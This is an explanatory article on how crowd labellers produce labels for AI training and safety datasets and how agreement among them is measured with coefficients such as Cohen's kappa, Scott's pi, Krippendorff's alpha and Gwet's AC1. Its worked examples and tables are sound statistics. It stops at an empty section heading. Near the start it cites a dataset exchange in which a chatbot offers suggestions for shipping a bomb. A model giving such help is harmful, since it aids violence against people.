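# Agreement Among Non-Expert Labellers and the Noise in Crowd Labels

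## What is a crowd label, and why ask several people for the same one?

Developers of AI systems pay people to sort and judge data, and use the results to train and test the systems. Each judgement is a label, such as "cat" for a photograph, "angry" for a product review or "unsafe" for a chatbot's answer. The person who gives it is a labeller, and the thing labelled is an item. Crowd labels come from groups of people who mostly lack professional knowledge of what they label. Usually several of them judge the same item separately, and the developer merges their labels into one.

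### One item, from instructions to stored label

A user asks a chatbot how to ship a bomb to a friend without getting caught. The chatbot replies that it cannot tell whether the user is joking, but still offers several suggestions. The exchange comes from a dataset that researchers at the chip company NVIDIA built to train filters for dangerous chatbot conversations. *Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) describes how such an exchange gets its label.

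The labeller starts from written guidelines, which define a list of hazards such as violence, harassment and breaches of privacy, with examples of each. The guidelines tell the labeller to judge the exchange in context instead of reacting to single words, and to pick the smallest set of hazards that fits. "Safe" is for exchanges with nothing wrong in them. If an exchange is harmful in a way the list does not cover, the labeller picks "Other" and describes the harm. A labeller who cannot decide picks "Needs Caution". The bomb exchange was labelled as illegal weapons and criminal planning.

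At least three members of a 12-person team labelled each item. Their leads told them not to look at one another's work, since a labeller who copies a colleague adds no information. Two or three times a week, the leads rechecked a random 15% of the items that three people had finished and sent back corrections with short explanations. The team produced 86,736 labels this way.

The dataset stores much simpler labels for training than the ones the labellers entered. Ghosh and colleagues collapsed 22 hazard categories into "unsafe", counted "Needs Caution" as safe, and took a majority vote. If two labellers choose "Needs Caution" and the third chooses "Violence", the stored label is "safe". A developer who wanted a stricter filter could count "Needs Caution" as unsafe, and the same three answers would then produce the label "unsafe". The labellers don't make that decision, and the stored label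 doesn't record it.

Other projects differ in the details but follow much the same steps. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labelling teams. They found that teams across disciplines design the task, choose and train labellers, collect the labels, check their quality, and then either repair the labels or settle on final ones.

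### Why one labeller is not enough

A single label doesn't show whether another person would have given the same one, and often they would not. For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), people relabelled prompts from WildGuardMix, an existing collection of safe and unsafe requests to chatbots, and 27.5% of the prompts received a different harmful-or-harmless label from the original. That is far more than a typical dataset would show, because the researchers deliberately picked borderline prompts that a strong automatic filter had misjudged. But borderline prompts are where a developer most needs to know how much people agree on a label.

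The usual remedy is a majority vote, which keeps the label that more than half of the labellers chose. It works when different people make mistakes on different items, for example by misreading them when tired, because the rest of the group can outvote each mistake. In *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023) reviewed 591 publications that introduced text datasets and found that teams mostly chose their final labels by majority vote. Only three datasets reported a probabilistic method, which can give some labellers more weight than others.

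*BabelSafe* (2026), a test of chatbot safety in 13 language settings, gives some idea of what a vote can do. Ten people judged whether each sampled chatbot response broke a stated safety rule. Taken one at a time, their answers matched the dataset's own label 72.6% of the time. The majority of the ten matched it for 82.7% of responses, even though the researchers counted every five-to-five tie as a miss. The dataset's labels came from a language model, however, so the gain is in agreement with that model, and the model could be wrong. (The ties also explain why many projects prefer an odd number of labellers.)

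Collecting several labels for an item also shows how contested it is. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) reports how votes among five labellers split on six tasks. At least four labellers chose the same answer for 89.9% of items on one image task, but for 44.8% on a task with very long texts and guidelines of about 27,500 characters. A vote can produce a winner in either case, but a developer has less reason to trust an answer that wins three to two, and couldn't see that split with only one labeller.

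### Who the labellers are

Microtask workers pick up short jobs from online platforms and earn a small sum for each. In *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (Dawn, 2025), AFP interviewed a Venezuelan woman in Medellín who works for five such platforms and earns between 5 and 25 US cents a task. Contracted raters have steadier work with an outsourcing firm, which employs them to judge search results or chatbot answers for a large technology company. Researchers also recruit students, who are easy to reach, and volunteers, who label galaxies or bird calls because they enjoy it.

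"Non-expert" is a loose term for all these people, because a labeller can lack subject knowledge, training in the guidelines, or practice, and may have one without the others. The labellers in *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* came from a professional labelling firm, had at least two years' experience, and went through a pilot round first. Two of their tasks involved medical text, but none of the work required medical expertise, because the guidelines tied each label to explicit patterns in the wording. A cardiologist on the first day of the same job would have had subject knowledge but no practice or training in the guidelines.

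The distinction affects what a developer can fix. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) notes that novices' labels vary more, and that feedback, worked examples and repetition make them more consistent. But feedback on the guidelines can't teach a labeller contract law, and for legal text the paper says subject experts are often essential. Missing training seems to be common even among people who label for a living. In a survey of 160 US data workers for Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, 87% said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. A union with a stake in the answer helped run the survey, so the exact share deserves some caution.

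Online crowds became a standard source of labels in the late 2000s, when researchers began posting work on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Klie and colleagues trace the case for using crowds to a 2008 study by Snow and colleagues, one of several that found crowd workers could produce data of similar quality to experts'. By 2010 Callison-Burch and Dredze had set out the basic safeguards of giving each item to several people and mixing in control items to check who is reliable.

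Since then chatbots have become good enough that a layperson can't spot many of their mistakes in chemistry or mathematics, and developers have looked for people who can. In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI dismissed about 500 generalist labellers, a third of its labelling team, according to The Week's *Elon Musk-led xAI fires around 500 Grok AI trainers* (2025). The company said it planned to expand its specialist team tenfold, according to Gulf News' *Elon Musk’s xAI cuts 500 jobs in Grok shake-up*. By August 2026 Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or roughly $130 each, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists coders, legal experts and investment bankers among the recruits of such firms, with some rates at $150 an hour or more.

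Low-paid crowd work still exists. AFP found both high and low pay within Scale AI, where one subsidiary, Outlier, advertised $30 to $50 an hour for biologists and Malay speakers, while another, Remotasks, paid around one cent for some tasks.

### What developers do with the labels

The simplest use of these labels is as training examples. Ghosh and colleagues further trained a general language model on thousands of labelled conversations until its "safe" and "unsafe" classifications tended to match the stored labels. The resulting model can filter messages between a chatbot and its users.

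Chatbots learn partly from comparisons, in which a labeller reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one, or the less harmful one. People cannot do this for every answer a chatbot produces in training, so developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers to requests. In the standard method, if the first answer scores *d* points more than the second, the predicted chance that a labeller would prefer it is 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)). A gap of zero means even odds, one point means 73%, and three points means 95%. Training adjusts the scores so that these chances fit the labellers' choices. The developer then uses the reward model in place of labellers, training the chatbot to give answers that score highly.

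A comparison label records which of two answers a labeller preferred, so a developer can't assume that the winner is an example of good conduct. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) audited the Helpful and Harmless dataset, a well-known set of comparisons in which crowd workers were asked only to pick the less harmful of two answers. Some of the winning answers were themselves harmful, including explicit replies to dangerous requests, and had won because the alternative was worse.

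Researchers also use labels to test models. In some tests, a model's score is the share of items on which it matches an answer key. In others, people rate the model's output, such as the fluency of its translations, or take the test themselves to provide a human score for comparison. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, catalogued 2,667 labelling tasks in 1,603 papers on language technology from 2018 to 2025. Papers often left out how the labellers had been trained and how far they agreed, especially in studies that used people to evaluate models. Without those details, readers can't judge how reliable the labellers were.

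### When everyone makes the same mistake

To check labellers, a project needs some items whose answers it already trusts. These answers are called gold labels, and they often come from experts. They usually cover only a small part of the data, because a team with a trusted answer for every item wouldn't need labellers. Some researchers call the winner of a majority vote a "silver label" to show that it has weaker backing. Gold labels can also be wrong, since they are only the answers people have accepted as correct. Klie and colleagues cite an estimate that 6.1% of the items are wrong in the answer key of CoNLL-2003, a widely used test of finding names in text.

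A team without gold labels can still check whether its labels are reliable, meaning that repeating the labelling would give the same results. But reliable labels can still be invalid, meaning that they don't capture what they are meant to capture. Suppose a user asks how to get mould off bathroom tiles, and a chatbot recommends mixing bleach and vinegar, which gives off chlorine gas. Five labellers who don't know this all mark the answer harmless because it looks like an ordinary household tip. Five more people with the same gap in their knowledge would do the same, so the label is reliable but wrong. A majority vote can't correct an error that every labeller makes, and without any disagreement the developer has no sign of a problem. Hiring a hundred more labellers from the same pool would make the developer more confident in the label without correcting it.

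Experts are not exempt. *Counting on Consensus* warns that a uniform group of experts may agree closely while amplifying the biases its members share.

A label can be invalid for its intended use even when every labeller is right. In the NVIDIA project, labellers judged each conversation as a whole to keep the work manageable. If a user asked for help with a bomb and the chatbot refused, they could all correctly mark the conversation unsafe, even though the refusal was harmless. A filter trained to treat that reply as dangerous would learn to block refusals. Ghosh and colleagues therefore had three language models vote on the reply alone whenever people had marked the conversation unsafe, and the filter became substantially better at judging replies.

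Klie and colleagues write that labels must be reliable before anyone can infer that they are valid, but that reliability does not establish validity, which nobody can measure directly. Teams measure agreement instead, as did seven of the ten researchers Harvey and colleagues interviewed. Four of the ten acknowledged that high agreement need not mean correct labels, but the researchers felt they often had to reach high agreement before outsiders would accept their data.

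## How is agreement between labellers calculated?

Most measures of agreement start from a count of matching labels. Suppose two labellers, A and B, each read the same 100 chatbot answers and mark every answer "harmful" or "harmless":

| | B: harmful | B: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: harmful** | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| **A: harmless** | 15 | 60 | 75 |
| **Total** | 35 | 65 | 100 |

A and B chose the same label for 20 + 60 = 80 of the 100 answers, so their percentage agreement, also called observed agreement, is 0.80. This measure is easy to explain but hard to compare across projects, because people who understand nothing about the task can still agree by chance. Artstein and Poesio (2008) point out in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that two people choosing at random between two equally likely categories will agree on half of the items, but on only a third if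 there are three categories. A project could therefore raise its percentage agreement just by merging categories.

Chance-corrected coefficients allow for this by comparing the matches with what guessing would have produced:

coefficient = (*O* − *E*) / (1 − *E*)

*O* is the observed agreement, and *E* is the expected agreement, the share of items on which the labellers would match by chance. The top of the fraction, *O* − *E*, is the amount by which A and B's agreement exceeds chance, and the bottom, 1 − *E*, is the largest amount possible. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and below-chance agreement gives a negative number.

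*O* comes straight from the table. *E* doesn't, because nothing in the table shows which labels were guesses. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, stress that *E* always follows from a model that somebody has chosen of how labels would fall by chance. There are plenty of models to choose from: Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, cite a comparison from 1988 that already covered 43 measures for unordered categories. Five well-known ones give these results for A and B:

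| Coefficient | Expected agreement *E* | Result |
|---|---|---|
| S | 0.500 | 0.600 |
| Scott's pi | 0.580 | 0.524 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.575 | 0.529 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.578 | 0.526 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.420 | 0.655 |

The observed agreement is 0.80 in every row, so the whole difference between 0.52 and 0.66 comes from *E*.

### Five models of guessing

The simplest coefficient, S, rests on the assumption that a guessing labeller picks every category equally often, so *E* = 1/*k* for *k* categories. Here *k* is 2, so *E* is 0.50 and S is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60.

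One problem with S is that *k* counts every category on the form, including those nobody uses. If the form had a third option that neither A nor B ever picked, S would rise to 0.70 even though the labels were the same. AgreeStat's *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, a handbook chapter by the inventor of AC1, dismisses this objection on the ground that padding a form to raise the score is malpractice. But a form can be long without any intent to raise the score. NVIDIA's labellers chose among 22 hazard categories, and a list that long can easily include some that almost never come up.

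Scott's pi, from 1955, takes the guessing rates from the labels themselves. Put all 200 labels in a bag: 60 say "harmful" (25 from A and 35 from B) and 140 say "harmless". Draw one, put it back, and draw again. If *p* is the share of "harmful" labels in the bag, the chance that the two draws match is

*E* = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

With *p* = 0.30, chance agreement is 0.09 + 0.49 = 0.58, and pi is 0.22 / 0.42 = 0.524. With more than two categories, chance agreement is the sum of the squares of each category's share.

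Cohen's kappa, from 1960, uses a separate bag for each labeller, on the assumption that each has a personal tendency to say "harmful". If A says it at rate *a* and B at rate *b*, then

*E* = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

Here that is 0.25 × 0.35 + 0.75 × 0.65 = 0.575, and kappa is 0.225 / 0.425 = 0.529.

With separate bags, the same number of disagreements gives a higher kappa when one labeller is consistently stricter. A and B disagree about 20 answers, and B is stricter in 15 of them. If the disagreements had split ten and ten, kappa would be 0.524, the same as pi. If B had been stricter in all 20, kappa would be 0.545 and pi would still be 0.524. Hayes and Krippendorff think this disqualifies kappa as a measure of reliability, because a consistent difference between two labellers is a sign of unreliable data and shouldn't improve the score.

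Artstein and Poesio accept the point about reliability but defend kappa for another purpose. They give the example of an investor who consults two analysts, one inclined to say "buy" and the other "sell". The analysts won't often agree, but when they do, the investor has more reason to trust their advice than if both were optimists. In crowd work, though, a team typically has several people label a sample to learn whether *other* people would label the rest the same way. This is a question about reliability, so it calls for pi or alpha. The difference between kappa and these measures is usually small. *Judging the Judges* (2024), a study of language models used as graders, notes that pi and kappa are equal when the two labellers use each category as often as each other.

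Krippendorff's alpha goes back to a single bag, but without putting the first label back before drawing the second, so that no label can match itself. The chance of a match is then

*E* = (60 × 59 + 140 × 139) / (200 × 199) = 0.578

Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, writes the coefficient in terms of disagreement as α = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where observed disagreement *D*ₒ is 1 − *O* and expected disagreement *D*ₑ is 1 − *E*. For A and B, this gives 1 − 0.20 / 0.422 = 0.526.

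AC1 comes from a different view of what guessing is. With the other four coefficients, *E* is the agreement that would result if every label were a guess. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, argues that people guess only on the items they can't decide, and that a match is due to chance only if at least one of the two guessed. A guess between two categories produces a match half the time, so *E* should be half the share of items that involve a guess. Nobody can observe that share either. Gwet approximates it by 4*p*(1 − *p*), which equals 1 when the labels divide evenly between the categories and shrinks as one category takes over. Half of that is

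*E* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.30, *E* is 0.42 and AC1 is 0.38 / 0.58 = 0.655. (For *q* categories, add up *p*(1 − *p*) over all of them and divide by *q* − 1.)

The approximation looks too high for this table. It implies that 84 of the 100 answers involved a guess. Under Gwet's assumptions, A and B should have disagreed on half of those, or 42, but they disagreed on only 20. Gwet shows that the approximation works well when nearly all items belong to one category, which is the case AC1 was invented for.

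To test these coefficients, suppose that A and B stop reading the answers and each mark a random 30% of them "harmful". They would still agree on about 58% of the answers. Pi, kappa and alpha would be about zero, as most people would want, but S would be 0.16 and AC1 would be 0.28. Menzner and Leidner point out that AC1 and coefficients with a fixed *E* can be above zero even when labels are random. They advise teams to choose a coefficient before seeing the results, so that nobody can pick the one that gives the highest number. There is less to gain from this when the categories are about equally common, because the coefficients differ less. In an example from AgreeStat, two labellers put 47.5% of their labels in one category, and all five coefficients are 0.50 or 0.51.

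### Is alpha the same as Cohen's kappa?

*Counting on Consensus* states that alpha is mathematically equivalent to Cohen's kappa when two people assign unordered categories and no labels are missing. The table for A and B is exactly that case, and the two coefficients differ, at 0.526 and 0.529. Krippendorff's own account relates alpha to a different coefficient. Hayes and Krippendorff write that in this case alpha is "asymptotically equal" to Scott's pi, meaning that the two converge as the number of items grows. For *N* items the exact relation is

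α = π + (1 − π) / 2*N*

For A and B, alpha is 0.524 + 0.476 / 200 = 0.526. Alpha is Scott's pi with a correction for small samples. If A and B had labelled 10,000 answers in the same proportions, alpha would be 0.524, while kappa would still be 0.529.

Very small examples can hide the difference between alpha and kappa. Krippendorff works through ten items labelled by two people and gets an alpha of 0.095. For the same labels, kappa is 0.091 and pi is 0.048. Alpha is close to kappa here because its small-sample correction happens to be about as large as the gap between pi and kappa. With 1,000 items in the same proportions, alpha would be 0.048 and kappa would still be 0.091.

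*Applying Reliability Metrics to Co-Reference Annotation*, an early paper on labelling which words in a text refer to the same thing, also calls kappa and alpha equivalent. It derives one from the other by showing that 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ and (*O* − *E*) / (1 − *E*) are the same expression. That is correct, but the coefficients are equal only if both use the same value of *E*. Treating them as equivalent does little harm when the dataset is large and the two labellers have similar habits. It matters more when one labeller is much stricter than the other, because kappa then leaves out part of the disagreement that alpha counts.

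### More than two labellers

When three people label an item, two may agree while the third doesn't. Fleiss' kappa, from 1971, handles this by counting pairs of labels. If three labels split two to one, only one of the three pairs matches, so the item's agreement is 1/3. In general, if *n* people label an item and *n*꜀ of them choose category *c*, the item's agreement is the sum of *n*꜀(*n*꜀ − 1) over all the categories, divided by *n*(*n* − 1). *O* is the average agreement over all items. *E* is calculated as for Scott's pi, by pooling everyone's labels.

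Suppose three people label another 100 answers. All three say "harmful" for 20 answers and "harmless" for 59. Twelve answers get one "harmful" vote, and 9 get two. The 79 unanimous answers count fully and the 21 split ones count a third each, so *O* = (79 + 7) / 100 = 0.86. There are 60 + 12 + 18 = 90 "harmful" labels out of 300, so *p* is again 0.30 and *E* is 0.58. Fleiss' kappa is 0.28 / 0.42 = 0.667.

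Artstein and Poesio explain that Fleiss' kappa, despite its name, extends Scott's pi and not Cohen's kappa. If a paper reports only "kappa", it could be either Fleiss' or Cohen's. The difference between the two approaches shrinks as the number of labellers grows, because each person's habits have less effect on the total. In an experiment with 18 labellers, Artstein and Poesio compared alpha with a variant that estimated chance agreement from each labeller's own label frequencies, and found no difference beyond the third decimal place.

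Fleiss' kappa doesn't use the labellers' identities, so different people can label different items. But every item needs the same number of labels.

### When each person labels only some items

Crowd projects often can't meet even that condition. On a microtask platform, workers take as many jobs as they like, so one person might label a dozen items out of 10,000 and another 900. In a table of the results with a row for each worker and a column for each item, most of the cells will be empty. Some items will also have fewer labels than others, because a worker abandoned a job or the developer threw out a careless worker's labels.

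Cohen's kappa can use only the items that two particular people both labelled, and in a crowd there may be none. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) recommends alpha for such data. The study adds a language model to a group of human labellers and calculates alpha for the mixed group, to see whether the model agrees with people as closely as they agree with one another.

Krippendorff's own example has four labellers, twelve items and five categories, numbered 1 to 5. A dash marks a missing label.

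| Item | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 1 | 1 | – | 1 |
| Item 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Item 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Item 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Item 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Item 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Item 7 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Item 8 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Item 9 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Item 10 | – | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Item 11 | – | – | 1 | 1 |
| Item 12 | – | 3 | – | – |

The calculation excludes item 12 because it has only one label, with no other to compare it to. That leaves 40 labels on 11 items.

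The next step is to calculate the observed disagreement, *D*ₒ. Labellers disagreed on only three items. On items 2 and 8, one person differed from the other three, so three of the six pairs of labels don't match and the disagreement on each item is 0.5. On item 6, all four chose different categories, so the disagreement is 1. Each item counts in proportion to its number of labels, which is four for all three. The total is 4 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.5 + 4 × 1 = 8, and dividing by the 40 labels gives *D*ₒ = 0.20.

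For the expected disagreement, put the 40 labels in a bag. It holds nine 1s, thirteen 2s, ten 3s, five 4s and three 5s. The chance that two labels drawn without replacement are the same is

(9 × 8 + 13 × 12 + 10 × 9 + 5 × 4 + 3 × 2) / (40 × 39) = 0.221

So *D*ₑ is 0.779, and alpha is 1 − 0.20 / 0.779 = 0.743.

A team that kept only the items with all four labels would also lose items 1, 10 and 11, although everyone who labelled them agreed. Dropping those three would discard good evidence and lower alpha to 0.653 for the remaining eight items, making the labels look less reliable than they are.

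The calculation ignores missing labels. This is reasonable if a worker never saw the item, but less so if the worker skipped it because it was hard, since the hardest items then have fewer labels that could disagree. A developer also has to decide whether to count an answer of "unsure" as a missing label or as its own category.

### Ordered and numerical labels

All the coefficients so far treat every disagreement as equally bad. That makes sense for labels like "cat", "dog" and "horse", but on a five-point scale of harm, two people who answer 4 and 5 are much closer to agreeing than two who answer 1 and 5.

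Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. Each pair of categories gets a weight, from 0 for a match to 1 for the worst disagreement. The coefficient is 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the weighted observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the weighted disagreement expected by chance. As in Cohen's kappa, expected disagreement is calculated from each labeller's own distribution of labels. Artstein and Poesio give an example in which two people sort 100 remarks into statements, requests for information, and checks (questions to which the speaker already half knows the answer). They disagree on 12 remarks. Six disagreements are between statement and request, which has a weight of 1, and six are between request and check, which has a weight of 0.5 because the categories are closer. *D*ₒ is (6 + 3) / 100 = 0.09 and *D*ₑ is 0.49, so weighted kappa is 0.816, compared with 0.801 for ordinary kappa.

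Two sets of weights are common for numbered scales. Linear weights grow in proportion to the distance between two labels, so on a five-point scale a gap of one point counts 0.25 and a gap of two counts 0.5. Quadratic weights grow with the square of the distance, so the same gaps count 0.06 and 0.25. Quadratic weights penalise small differences less, so researchers should report which set they used.

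Weighted kappa is for two labellers who have both labelled every item. Alpha can also weight disagreements by size, for any number of labellers and with missing labels, by using a distance between labels instead of only checking whether they match. For numbers, the distance is the squared difference, so 1 and 4 are nine times as far apart as 1 and 2. For ranks, whose steps may not be equal, the distance depends on how many of the labels in the data lie between the two ranks. In Krippendorff's calculations for the table above, alpha is 0.743 if the labels 1 to 5 are treated as names, 0.815 if they are treated as ranks, and 0.849 if they are treated as numbers. Alpha rises because most of the disagreements are between neighbouring values.

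The difference can be much larger than that. Hayes and Krippendorff had five people rate 40 newspaper articles on how strong each made a political challenger look, from "sure loser" to "likely winner". Some people skipped articles, so there were 159 ratings instead of 200. Alpha was 0.48 when the four answers were treated as unordered categories and 0.76 when their order was taken into account. A team that ignored the order might have rewritten guidelines that were working tolerably well.

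*In Crowd Veritas* (2025), a study of crowd workers who judged whether statements were true, used alpha for the same reason. Cohen's kappa covers only two people, and Fleiss' kappa ignores the order of the answers. The workers' agreement was low among statements that one fact-checking organisation had put in the same category, with an alpha between −0.02 and 0.1. This is partly to be expected, because statements of similar truthfulness leave labellers few real differences to agree on.

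### One rating or an average of several?

For numerical ratings, such as a score from 1 to 100 for the fluency of a translation, many fields use the intraclass correlation. Scores vary partly because the items differ and partly because the people rating them do. The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variance that comes from the items. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean.) If *V* is the variance between items and *W* is the variance between ratings of the same item, the reliability of one rating is

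*V* / (*V* + *W*)

Alpha for numerical labels uses the same idea and equals 1 minus the ratio of the variance within items to the total variance.

The intraclass correlation has one version for a single rating and another for the average of several, and it is easy to mix them up. Averaging *m* people's independent ratings divides the noise by *m*, so the reliability of the average is

*V* / (*V* + *W*/*m*)

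Suppose *V* and *W* are both 100. One person's rating then has a reliability of 0.50, and the average of four people's ratings has a reliability of 0.80. Both figures are correct for the same ratings, and the right one to report depends on what the project will store. If it will store the average of four ratings for every item, the relevant figure is 0.80. If four people rated a trial batch but only one person will rate each remaining item, the relevant figure is 0.50.

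*Counting on Consensus* lists six versions, because there are also three ways to treat the raters. In the first, each item has its own random set of raters, as is usual in crowd work. In the second, the same people rate every item and are treated as a sample from a larger pool of possible raters. In the third, only those particular people are of interest, and the result usually measures consistency instead of exact agreement. The choice can change the result a lot. If one person rates three translations 2, 4 and 6, and another rates them 4, 6 and 8, the third version gives a perfect 1 for a single rating, because the second person is always two points higher. The second version counts that difference as disagreement and gives 0.67. A developer who plans to use different people's scores interchangeably needs the lower figure.

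An ordinary correlation would also be a perfect 1 here, as would Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency unrelated to Krippendorff's alpha. Hayes and Krippendorff reject Cronbach's alpha for checking labels because it doesn't measure how far apart the ratings are.

### Several labels per item, and labels with a position

When people can choose several labels for one item, agreement depends on what counts as a match. In an example from Menzner and Leidner, three people looked for 31 kinds of bias in news sentences. For one sentence, the first person picked two kinds that nobody else picked. The second picked three, and the third picked two of those three. If a kind that two people both left unpicked counts as a match, their average agreement is 0.89. If only the picked kinds count, and agreement is the number both people picked divided by the number either picked, it is 0.22. Alpha can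 work with either definition. The first suits a safety checklist, where somebody has to confirm that each fault is absent. The second is more informative for most labelling tasks, because kinds that nobody picked, 26 of them in this example, don't raise the score.

Agreement is harder to calculate for spans and segments, because labellers decide where each label goes as well as what it is. For names in a text, teams often treat one person's highlights as the answer key and score the other's against them. If one highlights "San Francisco" and the other "San Francisco Bay", an exact-match score counts that as a complete miss. Near misses also lower the scores for section breaks. Artstein and Poesio describe two people who divide 50 remarks into two sections and place the break one remark apart. The two labellers agree on 48 of the 50 positions, yet Fleiss' kappa is only 0.65. *Segmentation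 Similarity and Agreement* (2012) argues that most coefficients drastically underestimate agreement on such tasks because they give no credit for near misses. Krippendorff designed versions of alpha for spans that measure how much of each span fails to overlap, and the Annenberg School for Communication's *Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* page offers software for them. For objects in images, Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst (2026), in *KαLOS finds Consensus*, first match different people's outlines of the same object, mainly by how much they overlap, and then calculate alpha on the names given to each object. If a labeller didn't outline an object that others found, that counts as a disagreement if they were assigned the image and as missing data if they weren't.

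### Which coefficient fits which labels

| Kind of label | Who labels what | Suitable coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Unordered categories | Two people label every item | Scott's pi or Krippendorff's alpha; Cohen's kappa if only those two people matter |
| Unordered categories | Every item gets the same number of labels | Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha |
| Unordered categories | Some labels are missing | Krippendorff's alpha |
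| Ordered categories | Two people label every item | Weighted kappa, or alpha with a distance for ranks |
| Ordered categories | More people, or some labels missing | Alpha with a distance for ranks |
| Numbers | Different people rate different items | Intraclass correlation (first version), or alpha with squared differences |
| Numbers | The same people rate every item | Intraclass correlation (second version, for exact agreement) |
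| Several labels per item | Any | Alpha with a distance between sets of labels |
| Spans of text or objects in images | Any | A version of alpha for spans, or matching first and then alpha |

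## What does an agreement score show, and what does it miss?

Suppose A and B label two batches of 100 chatbot answers as harmful or not, and disagree on ten answers in each batch. Their kappa is 0.80 for the batch where harmful answers are common, but 0.11 for the batch where they are rare.

| | Harmful answers common | Harmful answers rare |
|---|---|---|
| Both say harmful | 45 | 1 |
| Only A says harmful | 5 | 5 |
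| Only B says harmful | 5 | 5 |
| Both say harmless | 45 | 89 |
| **Percentage agreement** | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| **Cohen's kappa** | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| **AC1** | 0.80 | 0.89 |

### Why kappa collapses when a category is rare

In the rare batch, A and B each mark 6 answers harmful and 94 harmless. Two people who each picked 6 answers at random would match on about 89 of the 100, nearly always because both said "harmless". Chance agreement is 0.887, so kappa is 0.013 / 0.113 = 0.11. AC1's estimate of chance agreement moves in the opposite direction, to 0.113, which makes AC1 0.787 / 0.887 = 0.89. Researchers call high percentage agreement with low kappa the "kappa paradox".

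In *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, Vach and Gerke (2023) defend kappa's low value. If A and B each mark only 6 answers harmful, they can't disagree on more than 12, so their percentage agreement can't fall below 0.88, and 0.90 is close to the worst possible result. AC1 barely reflects this. In Vach and Gerke's own example, two raters each rate 90% of cases positive and disagree as often as those rates allow, which gives a kappa of −0.11 and an AC1 of 0.76.

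The case for the high value starts from Gwet's view that people guess only on items they can't decide. A recipe for lentil soup is easy to judge, so when A and B both call it harmless, they really do agree and the match should count. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) argue for AC1 using their own data, in which three evaluators sorted 57 clinical trials by whether the researchers had assigned individuals or whole communities to treatments. All three gave the same answer for 84% of the trials, but kappa was only 0.04, while AC1 was 0.88. Zec and colleagues found the AC1 value far more plausible and suggest using AC1 routinely.

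The counts show little agreement on the label "community". One evaluator never chose it, another chose it four times and the third six times. The 48 unanimous trials must therefore all have been labelled "individual", and the two evaluators who used "community" agreed on only one of the nine trials that either of them gave that label. The evaluators also sorted the trials by design with an AC1 of 0.78, even though Zec and colleagues write that the evaluators lacked the expertise to recognise the less common designs.

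Reporting agreement for each category settles much of this dispute. In the rare batch, when one labeller says "harmless", the other agrees 95% of the time (89 of 94), but when one says "harmful", the other agrees only 17% of the time (1 of 6). In the common batch, both figures are 90%. A team building a filter for harmful answers mostly needs the 17% figure. If it can report only one number, kappa is therefore the more useful warning, although a kappa of 0.11 doesn't mean that A and B are careless.

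### From agreement to accuracy

Under some strong assumptions, a team can work out how accurate its labellers are from how often they agree. Suppose every item has one correct label out of two, both labellers are right with probability *p*, and their mistakes are independent. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

If each is right 80% of the time, they agree on 0.64 + 0.04 = 68% of items. Working backwards from an agreement of *O*,

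*p* = (1 + √(2*O* − 1)) / 2

An agreement of 68% gives an accuracy of 80%, and an agreement of 90% gives 94.7%. (Two people who are wrong 80% of the time would also agree on 68% of items, so the team has to assume that its labellers do better than chance.)

The same calculation helps to explain the two batches. If A and B are each right 94.7% of the time, they will on average produce the common batch when half the answers are harmful and the rare batch when only 0.8% are. About 95% of one person's "harmful" labels are correct in the common batch, but only about one in eight are correct in the rare batch, because there are so many harmless answers that the ones mislabelled as harmful outnumber the harmful answers labelled correctly.

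The formula's weakest assumption is that labellers make mistakes independently. Suppose one item in five misleads both labellers into giving the same wrong label, and they label everything else correctly. They agree on every item, so the formula gives an accuracy of 100%, but their actual accuracy is 80%. The formula also overestimates accuracy when only some mistakes are shared. If half of each labeller's errors come from items that mislead both and the rest are independent, two labellers with 80% accuracy will agree on 82% of items, and the formula will give an accuracy of 90%.

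Labellers can make the same mistakes because they take the same shortcuts. Harvey and colleagues mention labellers who judge sentiment from keywords instead of reading the text, and two people who do this will mislabel the same sarcastic reviews. *Counting on Consensus* warns that tight deadlines encourage such shortcuts and so may raise agreement.

Disagreement is firmer evidence about accuracy than agreement is. If a two-way choice has one correct answer, exactly one of two labellers is wrong whenever they disagree. With 68% agreement, they make at least 32 errors between them per 100 items, so their average accuracy can't be above 84%, whether or not their mistakes are independent. The agreement rate therefore sets an upper limit on average accuracy, but no useful lower limit.

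### How high is high enough?

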